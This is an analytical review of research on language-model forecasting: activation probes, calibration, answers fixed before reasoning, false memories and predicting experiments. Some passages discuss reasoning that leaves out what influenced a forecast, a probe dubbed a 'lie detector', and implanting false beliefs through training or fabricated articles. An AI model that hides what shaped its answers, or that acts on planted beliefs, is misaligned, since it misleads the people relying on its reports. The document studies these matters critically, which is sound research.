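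A conversion table may stop working when the questions change. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested this on factual questions with Qwen3-14B. A table fitted on one trivia set cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's stated confidence on that set from 0.178 to 0.013, but left an average ECE of 0.274 on three other sets. A probe fitted on the same trivia set did much better on the other three, with ECEs between 0.014 and 0.078.

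EF-8B's probe was still better calibrated than the model's stated confidence on unfamiliar forecasts, but by a smaller margin. The probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.064 on questions from Sky Sports, compared with 0.089 for stated confidence, and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera, compared with 0.178.

Unlike EF-8B's probe, the GLM models' probes also seem better at ranking. Some of that advantage came from reasoning that already contained a draft answer or probability. After the researchers removed those cases, GLM-4.5-Air's probe still led by 0.11, but GLM-4.7-Flash's lead fell to 0.055, which chance could explain. Sarfati and colleagues do not give knowledge cutoffs for the GLM models, so some of the models' answers could be memories of the outcome.

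### Forecasts before the reasoning

The probe ranked EF-8B's forecasts almost as well when given only the prompt (AUROC of about 0.76). This suggests the model has formed much of its forecast before it writes any reasoning.

Sarfati and colleagues tested this on a larger model from the same family, Eternis-Forecaster 32B. They inserted an empty reasoning section after the prompt and made the model answer immediately. The forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two newer sets. The model's confidence also barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two conditions. Reasoning raised accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 percentage points.

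These models' answers vary from run to run even under the same conditions, so the reasoning did not necessarily cause the change in the remaining 33% of answers. A fairer baseline would compare two batches of answers, both given after reasoning.

When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The right answer was usually not among the candidates the model had considered. In the WikiProfile study, by contrast, reasoning recovered most of the stored facts that GPT-5 couldn't recall directly. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and the WikiProfile result covers only stored facts. But it fits the explanation that reasoning can help a model find a fact it has stored, but often can't supply evidence it lacks.

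Models can also commit early to answers that aren't forecasts. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that they could read the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' activations long before the written reasoning revealed them, especially on easy recall questions.

The forced answers also show how undecided the model is. Sarfati and colleagues took its eight likeliest answers and measured the spread of probability across them as

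H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is 0 if one answer has all the probability, 0.69 if two answers have half each, and 2.08 if all eight are equally likely. In the third of questions with the lowest H, the forced answer was right 54% of the time and the reasoned answer 56%. In the middle third, reasoning raised accuracy from 35% to 39%, and in the highest third from 9% to 13%. A program that let the model skip its reasoning on the more settled questions cut the generated text by 30 to 47%, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

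### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

If a model decides before it reasons, its reasoning may not fully explain the decision. To test this, Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from EF-8B's prompts and compared the new forecasts and reasoning with the originals. In 460 of the 1,303 comparisons, the stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs.

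A user who read only the reasoning would not have learned that the missing article mattered. But the 23% is an uncertain measure of hidden influence. The researchers averaged three forecasts before removing the article and three after. If individual forecasts on a question have a standard deviation of 10 points, two such averages will differ by more than 5 points over half the time even when the article has no effect. Some of the 107 cases may therefore be random variation, with no influence for the reasoning to disclose. The measure of reasoning also compares words and characters, so it could miss a small edit that reverses the meaning, such as changing "likely" to "unlikely".

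The researchers also added a false article to the prompts for 489 questions. EF-8B changed its forecast and mentioned the article on 81.2% of these questions, and changed its forecast without mentioning the article on only 2.5%. Being misled by the article was therefore a much more common problem in this test than failing to disclose its influence.

Sarfati and colleagues call their probe a "lie detector" because its estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of the 107 cases where the reasoning didn't change. The name is too strong, because the experiment doesn't test whether the model knew about the influence or meant to hide it. The probe also uses activations from the same runs that produce the stated probabilities, so its estimate could follow a purely random change just as well.

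### Forecasting or finding the answer in the articles

EF-8B was right 86 to 94% of the time when the articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and about 26 to 33% of the time when they didn't. Much of its success might therefore come from picking out an answer mentioned in the articles.

The study's figures allow a rough estimate. EF-8B was right about 37% of the time overall. If it was right 90% of the time with the answer in the articles and 30% without it, the articles must have contained the answer for about 12% of questions:

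0.12 × 0.90 + 0.88 × 0.30 ≈ 0.37

On these round figures, about 29% of the model's correct forecasts, a substantial minority, came from questions whose articles mentioned the answer.

A model may still have to forecast when an article contains the answer. An article from early June could name Svyrydenko as one of several possible prime ministers, and choosing her would take judgement. Journalists also mention likely outcomes more often than unlikely ones, so questions whose answers appear in the articles may be easier. To measure the effect of the mention, researchers could remove the name from the articles, keep everything else and ask the question again.

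Some questions in the future tense hardly require a forecast. One asks where the second leg of a Champions League play-off between Rangers and Club Brugge will be played. The search for articles found nothing, but a model that works out Brugge is the host only has to recall the name of its ground, the Jan Breydel Stadium. Another asks where a rapper charged with a terrorism offence will first appear in court. The answer is Westminster Magistrates' Court, where such cases in England normally begin. A wrong answer to either question could easily be a failure of memory.

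This makes the probe's success harder to interpret. On the same round figures, a signal that recorded only whether the articles contained the answer would have an AUROC of about 0.64, roughly halfway between guessing (0.5) and the probe's 0.76. The probe may also detect whether the model remembers a fact, such as the name of a football ground. Sarfati and colleagues don't report the probe's performance separately for questions with and without the answer in the articles, or for questions that mainly need recall, so it is unclear how well it detects bad judgement about uncertain events.

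### Self-report or self-knowledge

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". They think EF-8B has a calibrated estimate of its chances, but that something distorts the estimate when the model states it.

The equal AUROCs count against this reading, at least for EF-8B, because the stated probabilities rank the forecasts as well as the probe does. The probe adds the right scale, which it learned from thousands of outcomes. It may have learned, for example, that EF-8B usually gets questions about venues right and questions about surprise appointments wrong. EF-8B's activations certainly represent the subject of the question, but they may not represent how often the model is wrong about that subject.

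The probe's early success also fits this alternative. Before the reasoning begins, the activations are the same for every attempt at a question, so the probe must give every attempt the same score, whether the answer turns out right or wrong. Its AUROC is already about 0.76 at that point, so it must be mostly separating easy questions from hard ones. Xi and colleagues found the same pattern on factual questions. Their probe had an AUROC of up to 0.91 across questions, but only 0.65 for Qwen3-14B when comparing right and wrong answers to the same question.

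A stricter test would train a separate classifier on the same outcomes, using the question and articles but not the model's activations. If it did as well as the probe, hidden self-knowledge wouldn't be needed to explain the probe's performance. Sarfati and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations, since probes trained on shuffled labels performed close to chance and the length of the reasoning couldn't account for the GLM-4.5-Air result. But they don't report a classifier based on the text alone.

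In Kazei's experiments on factual questions, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B predicted right answers only 2.4 percentage points better than the best classifier that used the question and its category, and that difference was within the noise. On obscure facts, the probe did 2.5 points worse. EF-8B also descends from a Qwen3 model, though a larger one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit in models that reuse the same layers several times. Once the comparison accounted for question difficulty, activations early in the reasoning added little information about which questions the model would get right. But they could still help separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which difficulty alone can't do.

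Other evidence favours the self-report reading. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes could detect when a model was working from a corrupted intermediate result, but the model's stated confidence didn't reflect the corruption and depended more on whether the final answer looked plausible. Because the error was in the model's own working, this is a clearer case of a model failing to report internal information.

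GLM-4.5-Air also fits the self-report reading better than EF-8B does, because its activations contain information about ranking that its stated confidence lacks. But even for GLM-4.5-Air, the probe could have learned from the outcomes which questions are hard.

Sarfati and colleagues suggest training a model to state its probe's estimate. Xi and colleagues have done this for factual questions by replacing the confidence figures in Qwen3-14B's answers with the probe's scores and training the base version of the model on the result. On unfamiliar sets of questions, its ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Training on the same answers with the original figures left it at 0.522, so nearly all the improvement came from the new scores.

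Xi and colleagues also tried labelling each question with the share of the model's answers that were right. These labels were more accurate than the probe's scores, but the model trained on them had an ECE of 0.227. They suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they reflect information already in the activations. That supports the idea that models have useful information about their reliability that they don't state. But it doesn't show that the information was a judgement of confidence before the training, because a representation of the question's subject could also have made the scores easy to learn.

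Neither the probe nor the retrained model could detect firm misconceptions. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option regardless of the order of the choices, the probe still gave that answer a 67% chance of being right on average. These errors resemble the false birthplaces that a model retrieves in the same way as true ones.

### From factual questions to forecasts

The most direct way to test whether recall errors and prediction errors are the same kind of failure would be to train a probe on factual questions and then apply it to forecasts. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest studies train probes on one kind of question and apply them to another, but not to forecasts.

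*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne et al., 2025) trained probes on trivia questions in six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted whether the models would correctly name the country a city is in, a person's year of birth or the winner of an Olympic event. A classifier that used only the text of the question did slightly better than the probes on trivia, but worse on these other questions. So the probes were detecting something more general than which trivia topics are easy. But they did little better than chance on school mathematics problems that need several steps of reasoning.

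Some forecasts, such as naming the Jan Breydel Stadium, are close to trivia, while others, such as estimating a government's chance of surviving a vote, require combining several pieces of evidence. A trivia probe might therefore work on the first kind but fail on the second.

Other results on transfer are mixed. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on common misconceptions scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other factual benchmarks, though probes trained on each benchmark worked well. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable transfer between factual recall, logic and mathematics. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe for one error-related signal transferred well from a test of logical inference to trivia (0.93) but poorly in the other direction (0.59). Researchers would therefore also have to test whether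 a probe trained on forecasts works on facts.

A successful transfer could also mislead. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examined cases in which a model endorsed its own wrong answer or rejected its own right one. Probes meant to detect correctness often tracked the model's opinion of its answer instead. In all four models, a signal for that opinion transferred between mathematics and factual recall in both directions, while the signal for correctness did not.

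A probe that worked on both facts and forecasts might therefore show only that models represent confidence in an answer the same way in both cases. A good test would match the old facts and the later events in subject and wording, and put no articles in the prompt. It would also compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text, and check whether the probe can separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

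### What a decoded outcome shows

The probe in the Goodfire and Eternis study estimates whether a forecast will prove right. Other probes try to extract the forecast itself. *Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) used activations from seven models to predict voting in six national elections, and these predictions were sometimes better than those based on the models' answers. This could be useful to a forecaster, but it doesn't show that the models simulated an election, because they could simply have stored how people of a given age or region tend to vote.

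*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) separates three claims involved in saying that a model simulates a possible future: the model contains information about that future, it carries out a process that constructs that future, and the information influences what the model does. Each claim needs its own evidence. A probe that decodes a future outcome supports only the first claim.

Sion's experiments show how easily such a probe can mislead. Gemma 4 31B read the rules of a small network of paths and chose between two first moves. The experiments tested whether its activations contained a later step on the path it did not choose. In the pilot, the intended target always had the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could find it without following any path. In a later version, only two states were possible at the relevant step, one on each path. A program that identified the state on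 the chosen path and then named the other one got both members right in 82% of matched pairs, compared with 69% for the probe that looked for the unchosen state directly.

Sion then built pairs of networks in which the chosen move and the candidate states stayed the same but the correct continuation of the unchosen path changed. The probe identified that continuation correctly 52% of the time, about what guessing would give. It identified the continuation of the chosen path correctly 76% of the time, so it could at least detect this general kind of information.

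The same problem would arise with a probe that decoded "Svyrydenko" from a forecaster's activations. The model might have imagined how parliament would vote, but it might also have copied the name from an article or eliminated the only other candidate. A better experiment would use two prompts with the same names and nearly the same wording that differ only in which candidate has a majority in parliament. If the decoded name changed with the majority, copying would be a less plausible explanation. Even then, the model could be applying a stored rule that the candidate with a majority wins.

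To show that the decoded name affects the forecast, researchers would also have to change the name's representation inside the model and see whether the forecast changes as expected. Removing an article doesn't isolate the name's effect, because it changes everything the model computes from that article.

A failed probe is weak evidence too. Sion's first probe was right about only 2% of the matched pairs, compared with 20% for a simple method based on the text and the model's choice. But this type of probe later turned out to be unable to reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt, so we can infer very little from the first probe's failure about whether Gemma had considered the other path.

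## Do false memories spoil forecasts?

If a model misremembers what a central bank did at earlier meetings, its forecast of the bank's next interest rate decision may be less accurate. Recall errors would then cause some prediction errors, even if remembering and forecasting use separate mechanisms.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the team behind the live benchmark Prophet Arena, examined the first half of this chain. It used 100 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events. All had closed before October 2023, earlier than the knowledge cutoff of any model tested. The prompt told each model that if it truly remembered the event, it should name the outcome and give at least two details that it could know only from memory. Otherwise, the model had to say that it did not recognize the event and estimate the probabilities by reasoning.

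The models remembered entertainment events best. They remembered little about politics or about climate and weather, and they often claimed to recognize an event in these categories but got it wrong. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recognize events in every category, and almost everything they recalled about politics and weather was false. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it claimed to remember.

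The questions explain part of this pattern. One weather question is about the highest temperature in Miami on 29 August 2023. Regulators restricted Kalshi's election markets that year, so many political questions are about figures such as Joe Biden's approval rating on a particular day. Training data may contain few or no records of such figures. If a model confidently states a temperature it never read, it has invented a memory rather than forgotten the correct figure.

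Yang and colleagues also found that models remember events approximately. Asked which song was number one on the Billboard Hot 100 on 13 July 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered Olivia Rodrigo's "Vampire", but its evidence came from the chart dated 15 July, which it treated as the chart for the 13th. This is a very mild error, if it is one at all, because Billboard publishes each chart a few days before the date printed on it, so the chart dated 15 July was probably already out on the 13th.

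GPT-5 also forecast better than the two models with the most false memories. On Prophet Arena's live questions, its Brier score was 0.184, compared with 0.197 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.219 for Llama 4 Scout (lower is better). But a stronger model would probably be better at both remembering and forecasting, and on the live questions every model received recent news and market prices, which made memory less necessary. Yang and colleagues did not settle how much false memories harm forecasts.

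### Measuring recall on similar questions

Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, studied this using 2,650 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. 1,300 of the questions had settled in 2023 or 2024, and the other 1,350 were still open, with closing dates from September 2026 to the end of 2029. The researchers asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each question once, without giving the models any news.

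For the past questions, they used almost the same prompt as Yang and colleagues and gave each recalled outcome a score:

- 0 if the outcome is wrong
- 0.5 if the outcome is right but the supporting details contain clear errors
- 1 if both are right

Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the details with a web search. In the paper's opening example, a model correctly reports that Anna Sawai won an Emmy in 2024 but dates the ceremony to 22 September instead of 15 September. But this answer would probably get full marks, because the checker's instructions are to flag dates that are off by months or years, not days.

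The researchers then measured how well each model remembers events similar to the one it has to predict. For each question, they found the ten past questions with the most similar wording and labels, giving more weight to rare words, and averaged the model's recall scores on them. They left out past questions from the same Polymarket event as the question being predicted. For example, a question about the European Central Bank's next move might be matched with the past question "European Central Bank cuts rates in Oct meeting?"

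They related this average to the error of the forecast with a regression:

L(m, f) = β × R(m, f) + α(m) + γ(f) + ε(m, f)

L is the squared error of model m on question f, and R is the model's average recall score on the ten neighbours. The constant α accounts for some models being better than others on every question, and γ for some questions being harder for every model. ε is the remaining variation in error. The main quantity of interest is β, the change in error that goes with a rise in recall from 0 to 1.

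Because of α and γ, the estimate of β comes from comparing models on the same question. Suppose Gemini usually does slightly better than Sonnet but remembers the neighbours of one question unusually badly. If β is negative, Gemini's lead should shrink or reverse on that question.

Bhaskara and colleagues estimate β at −0.065, with a standard error of 0.023. A model with an average recall score of 0.8 would therefore have a squared error about 0.02 lower than one with a score of 0.5. The estimate stayed negative when they used 3, 5, 20 or 50 neighbours instead of 10.

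### False memories and missing ones

An average recall score can fail to distinguish a false memory from no memory, so the researchers reran the regression using the share of neighbours in each category. Because the shares always add up to 100%, one category has to be the baseline. They chose the category of right outcomes with some false details.

| What the model recalled about a neighbour | Effect on squared error | 95% interval |
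|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcome | 0.200 | 0.092 to 0.307 |
| No outcome | 0.066 | 0.003 to 0.129 |
| Right outcome, sound details | 0.015 | −0.044 to 0.073 |
| Right outcome, some false details | 0 (baseline) | |

These figures are for a rise from 0 to 100%, which is unrealistic. A rise of 30 percentage points means that the model misremembers the outcomes of three more of the ten neighbours, instead of getting only some details wrong. The squared error then rises by

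0.30 × 0.1996 ≈ 0.06

with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.09. That is a lot, since the models' average squared error on past questions was about 0.10. If the model had simply forgotten those three events, the rise would be only 0.02.

On this basis, Bhaskara and colleagues conclude that a model that recognizes it doesn't know an outcome does better than one that confidently misremembers it. The estimates are consistent with this, but the two intervals overlap, and the paper doesn't report a test of the difference. "Confidently" is also too strong, because the category includes every wrong outcome that a model claims to remember, and the models gave these answers less extreme probabilities than their correct ones. Each model answered only once, so some false memories may be errors it wouldn't repeat.

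The results also don't fit the paper's title very well. Approximate recall, in which a model knows the outcome but gets details wrong, was associated with prediction errors no larger than those for precise recall. Errors were larger only when the model recalled the wrong outcome or none at all.

### Past questions in the main regression

The regression has a more serious problem, which is apparent only from the appendix. The main text describes L as the loss on questions from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. But the regression uses 4,897 answers, and

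3 × 1,264 + 1,105 = 4,897

Those are the numbers of *past* questions for which each model gave a usable probability (1,264 each for the two Claude models and Gemini, and 1,105 for GPT-5.5). The appendix also defines this regression's loss as the squared error on resolved questions.

All of these questions had settled by the start of 2025. The paper gives the models' cutoffs as late 2024 for GPT-5.5 and early 2025 for the other three, so nearly all the outcomes could have been in the training data. The prompt also told the models to use any memory of the event. The main result therefore mostly compares two measures of memory. It shows that a model that misremembers some past events also tends to do worse on similar ones, which is hardly surprising.

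The same false memory could count twice. The researchers excluded neighbours from the same Polymarket event, but separate events can depend on the same fact. For example, a model that wrongly remembers an American recession in 2024 would get every question about it wrong.

The breakdown by type of error very probably has the same flaw, because it also uses the Brier loss. That loss requires known outcomes, and the open questions had none. The 0.06 figure is therefore best read as an estimate of how false memories cluster, not of how much they harm forecasts.

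Some of the 4,897 answers may still have involved real inference. Depending on the model, 21 to 33% of the answers to past questions named no remembered outcome, and the models had been prompted to reason in such cases. Analyzing only these answers would come closer to testing forecasting. But a model can use a memory even when its answer states that it has none, as GPT-5 did with Intel's share price. Recent forecasting benchmarks have largely avoided the problem by using only questions about the future. Li and colleagues say the benchmarks' designers didn't explicitly justify this change.

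### Open questions and market prices

The 1,350 open questions are a proper test of forecasting, but they had no outcomes when Bhaskara and colleagues wrote the paper, so the researchers used market prices instead. On a prediction market, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens might cost 30 cents, which implies a probability of about 30%. If a model forecasts 50%, its squared distance from the price is (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04.

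This is a reasonable substitute if the price is close to the true chance. The squared distance then equals the part of the expected Brier score that comes from misjudgement rather than chance. But the researchers set no minimum trading volume, so a few bets may have determined some of the prices. The traders also had access to roughly a year of news that the models had never seen. A large distance may therefore mean that a model lacked recent information, not that it reasoned badly from what it knew.

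The results depend on the comparison and the measure of distance. A negative coefficient means better recall of similar past events goes with forecasts closer to the market.

| Measure | Comparison | Coefficient on recall | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | Models on the same question | −0.028 | 0.008 |
| Absolute distance | Models on the same question | −0.045 | 0.003 |
| Log loss | Models on the same question | −0.061 | 0.38 |
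| Squared distance | Questions within a subject | 0.007 | 0.64 |
| Log loss | Questions within a subject | 0.014 | 0.80 |

When the researchers compare models on the same question, a recall score 0.3 higher goes with a squared distance about 0.009 lower, which is a small effect compared with the average of 0.074. They find no clear effect on log loss, which penalizes near-certain errors most heavily.

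In the within-subject comparison, the researchers account for how uncertain the market was but no longer hold the question fixed, and the relationship disappears. For someone who uses a single model, its recall of similar events seems to be little help in deciding which of its forecasts to doubt.

Across the four models, better recall didn't consistently go with closer forecasts either. Gemini had the highest average recall score (0.94, counting only questions for which it named an outcome), but its forecasts were the third closest to the market. GPT-5.5 had the lowest recall score, 0.88, and the closest forecasts. Four models are too few to show a trend.

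The paper's counts also don't match. It reports 5,724 forecasts on 1,897 open questions for this analysis, but it describes a dataset with only 1,350 open questions, and the four models produced 5,038 forecasts in total. Until the researchers explain the difference, even the small effect is doubtful.

Some of the open questions were due to close from September 2026 onward, so researchers can now start replacing the market prices with outcomes. They would then no longer rely on the market's judgement, and they would need no new forecasts.

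### Thin training data as a common cause

Even with real outcomes, a correlation would not show that false memories cause bad forecasts. Suppose one model's training data includes a lot of European financial news and another's includes very little. The first model will probably recall the European Central Bank's past decisions more accurately and have learned more about how the bank makes them. That general knowledge could improve its forecasts even if it never uses its memory of any particular decision.

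The regression's constants don't remove this problem. They account for a model that is better at everything and a question that is harder for every model, but not for a model trained on an unusually large amount of text about one subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) also attributes part of the unevenness in models' forecasting ability to data coverage, and calls for benchmarks that separate recall from probabilistic inference.

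Bhaskara and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a common cause. In control analyses, they replaced the ten nearest neighbours with randomly shuffled questions, the least similar questions, or questions from other subjects. None reproduced the relationship, though the paper gives no figures. The controls suggest that the relationship is specific to the topic. But the amount of training data also varies by topic, so having little data on a topic would produce the same pattern.

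The paper nevertheless recommends that developers prioritize reducing false memories over expanding models' knowledge. That advice assumes that false memories cause the prediction errors. If thin training data causes both kinds of error, expanding that knowledge is the better remedy, and training a model to answer "I don't remember" would not improve its forecasts.

A model with public training data would allow a better comparison. Researchers could count the documents on each topic, then compare topics that have similar coverage but differ in how accurately the model recalls them. If forecasts were still worse where the model had more false memories, thin coverage would be a less likely explanation.

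### Planting a false memory

An experiment could settle whether false memories make a model's forecasts worse by changing a memory and measuring the effect on its forecasts. The easiest way to give a model false information is to put it in the prompt, but this tests the effect of evidence the model has just read rather than of a memory. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) found that a single invented news article in the prompt reversed 74 to 82% of the forecasts that had opposed it, and *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) found that five such articles per question roughly doubled a small model's Brier score.

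A different drawback of correcting a memory through the prompt is that the model may not use the correction properly. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, found that models often move their forecasts in the right direction after new evidence, but by much too little. When Yang and colleagues added search results to the questions about past events, the models' answers often got worse for the events they remembered worst. They suspect that the models confused the many similar dates and figures in the results. If a forecast stayed the same after a correction in the prompt, the model might have ignored the correction.

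Training can plant a false memory more firmly. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they generated about 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained the model on these along with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One false fact was that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, when he actually joined it.

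The planted facts affected answers to questions that didn't mention them. A model that falsely believed cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used that belief when estimating how much bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. A false law of gravity changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Most of the trained beliefs also survived a debate with another model that argued against them, but beliefs that came only from a prompt often didn't. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) likewise found that beliefs set through the prompt were weaker under pressure.

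So a false memory would plausibly carry over to forecasts. But these tests measured whether the answers fitted the planted fact, not whether predictions came true. No published study seems to have planted or corrected a memory this way and then scored the model's forecasts.

Such a study could use a minor film prize whose winner went on to win the Oscar for Best Picture in, say, three of the past ten years. Researchers would train one copy of a model on documents with the true record and another on documents that falsely give the figure as eight. Both copies would get the same number of documents, so a lack of training data couldn't explain a difference between them. After checking that each copy recalls its own version, the researchers would ask both for the chance that this year's prize winner will also win the Oscar.

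They would also need forecasts on unrelated subjects, because the training could have side effects. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports that inserting a single false fact changed what a model made up in response to logically unrelated prompts. A false memory of the film prize should change forecasts about the Oscars but not about interest rates.

If both copies forecast 40% despite remembering different records, the memory had no effect on the forecast. The same result over many facts and questions, with a margin of error small enough to exclude any important effect, would be good evidence that false memories and bad forecasts are independent. If the correctly informed copy forecasts 30% and the misinformed copy forecasts 80%, the false memory changed the forecast. Training the misinformed copy on the true record should then bring its forecast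 back towards 30%, and that result would make the case for a causal link much stronger.

The researchers could measure this shift immediately, but they would need outcomes from many such questions to measure the harm to accuracy. If the true chance is 30%, a forecast of 80% adds (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25 to the expected Brier score.

Even if false memories caused bad forecasts, the two errors would still be different kinds of failure. A copy that wrongly remembers eight wins in ten and says 80% has reasoned sensibly from a false premise. A copy that correctly remembers three wins in ten, has no other relevant evidence and still says 80% has judged poorly. Both forecasts get the same score, but correcting the memory would improve only the first.

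## Predicting experiments and the effects of actions

How a planted memory would change a model's forecast is a question about the effect of an action. Such questions depend on a condition, unlike forecasts of the news. For example, anyone can check in June whether a council has abolished bus fares, but people can observe whether free fares fill the buses only if the council introduces them. Even then, nobody can observe how full the buses would have been with fares. When people reject an action, there is usually no record that could settle what it would have caused.

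A model can forecast well and still be wrong about the effects of actions. Suppose a clinic sends text reminders only to its forgetful patients, who miss 30% of their appointments without a reminder and 20% with one. The other patients miss 5%. A model trained on the clinic's records could be perfectly calibrated by forecasting 20% for anyone with a reminder and 5% for everyone else. But if it treated the difference as the effect of the reminders, it would predict that stopping them would reduce missed appointments, when the forgetful patients would actually go back to missing 30%.

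A Brier score can't expose this mistake, because the forecasts stay accurate for as long as the clinic keeps its policy. Researchers need cases in which somebody intervened, and randomized experiments are the best source. The experimenter divides people into two groups by chance and acts on only one of them, so that

effect = average outcome with the action − average outcome without it

Even this settles only the average. It doesn't show whether a particular patient would have turned up without the text.

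### Survey experiments

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments, which had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical Americans, the message or other material that one group in the experiment had seen, and the survey questions, and asked it to estimate how such people would answer. They then subtracted one group's simulated answers from another's to get a predicted effect.

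The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. An earlier working paper on the project, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covered 476 effects and reported a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match.

GPT-4's training data might have covered some of these experiments, so the researchers separately analyzed those whose results had not been published or posted by its knowledge cutoff. If memory explained the accurate predictions, the correlation should have been lower for these experiments, but in the working paper it was slightly higher, at 0.90. This is good evidence that GPT-4 was not recalling the results. It could still have drawn on older studies of similar messages, but a human expert would do that too.

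The size of the predicted effects is also evidence that GPT-4 was not recalling the results. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that GPT-4 systematically predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, whereas predictions based on memorized results should have been close to the real sizes.

A correlation doesn't show whether a model overstates every effect by the same factor. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is still a perfect 1. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a researcher who planned an experiment using the doubled predictions would recruit only a quarter of the people required.

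EF-8B's news forecasts had a similar fault, since its stated confidence ranked them fairly well but was on the wrong scale. Halving GPT-4's predictions would be the obvious correction if the exaggeration is about the same on new experiments. In a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts gave better results than either alone.

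Field experiments record what people do rather than what they say in surveys. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with weaker results on complex social issues. A percentage of correct answers isn't comparable with a correlation, so the figure doesn't show whether behaviour is harder to predict than opinion.

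The clinic's problem also arises in simulated surveys. In *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (2026), GPT, Claude and Gemini models simulated people's beliefs, actions and support for policies in different countries, and their reactions to 11 interventions. The models could reproduce the pattern of people's answers and still get the effects of the interventions wrong. The countries ranked in a different order when judged by how accurately the models described attitudes than by how accurately they predicted the effects. A company that checked a simulation only against existing opinion polls could therefore be badly misled about what an advertising campaign would change.

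It is also worth asking whether a model has a stable expectation about an experiment at all. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took pairs of conditions from Ashokkumar's collection and asked a range of models about them with 16 different prompts. Some prompts asked for the probability that one condition would produce the higher average. Others asked for a decision, such as which condition to choose for a follow-up experiment or whether to accept a bet at given odds. Smolin and Wilder then tried to account for all 16 answers with a single number z, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

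ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(z / (1 − z))

P is the probability that the model says yes, and a and b describe how a particular prompt turns belief into a decision.

For the most capable models, a belief inferred from one group of prompts predicted the answers to the rest well. The predictions put pairs of answers in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, both here and in two other subjects, kidney-disease screening and the party game Werewolf. Weaker models were much less consistent. This method suits uncertain beliefs better than MASK's check, which requires three matching answers. A model with a 60% belief would usually fail that check. But a model can be consistent and wrong, so the result doesn't show that its expectations come from understanding causes.

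### Accurate orbits without gravity

To understand causes, a system needs some kind of world model, meaning something inside it that lets it work out how a situation will change instead of only recalling stored answers. Accurate prediction does not prove that a system has one, as the example of planetary orbits shows.

Put a sun at the point (0, 0) and a planet on a circular orbit that takes it 60° further round every month. Last month the planet was at (1, 0), and now it is at (0.5, 0.87). On any circular orbit at constant speed,

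next position = 2 cos θ × current position − previous position

where θ is the angle the planet covers in one step. For 60°, 2 cos θ is 1, so the next position is (0.5 − 1, 0.87 − 0), or (−0.5, 0.87). That is correct, and the rule will be correct every month from then on. Yet it contains no masses and no gravity.

Now suppose the sun's mass suddenly doubles. The planet is moving too slowly to stay in its old orbit, so it swings inwards to a third of its original distance before moving out again. The rule, which forecast the original orbit perfectly, still predicts the same circle, so it is no use for predicting the effect of a change.

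Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found something similar in a real network. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million sequences of simulated planetary positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

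F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

for a planet and a sun with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r.

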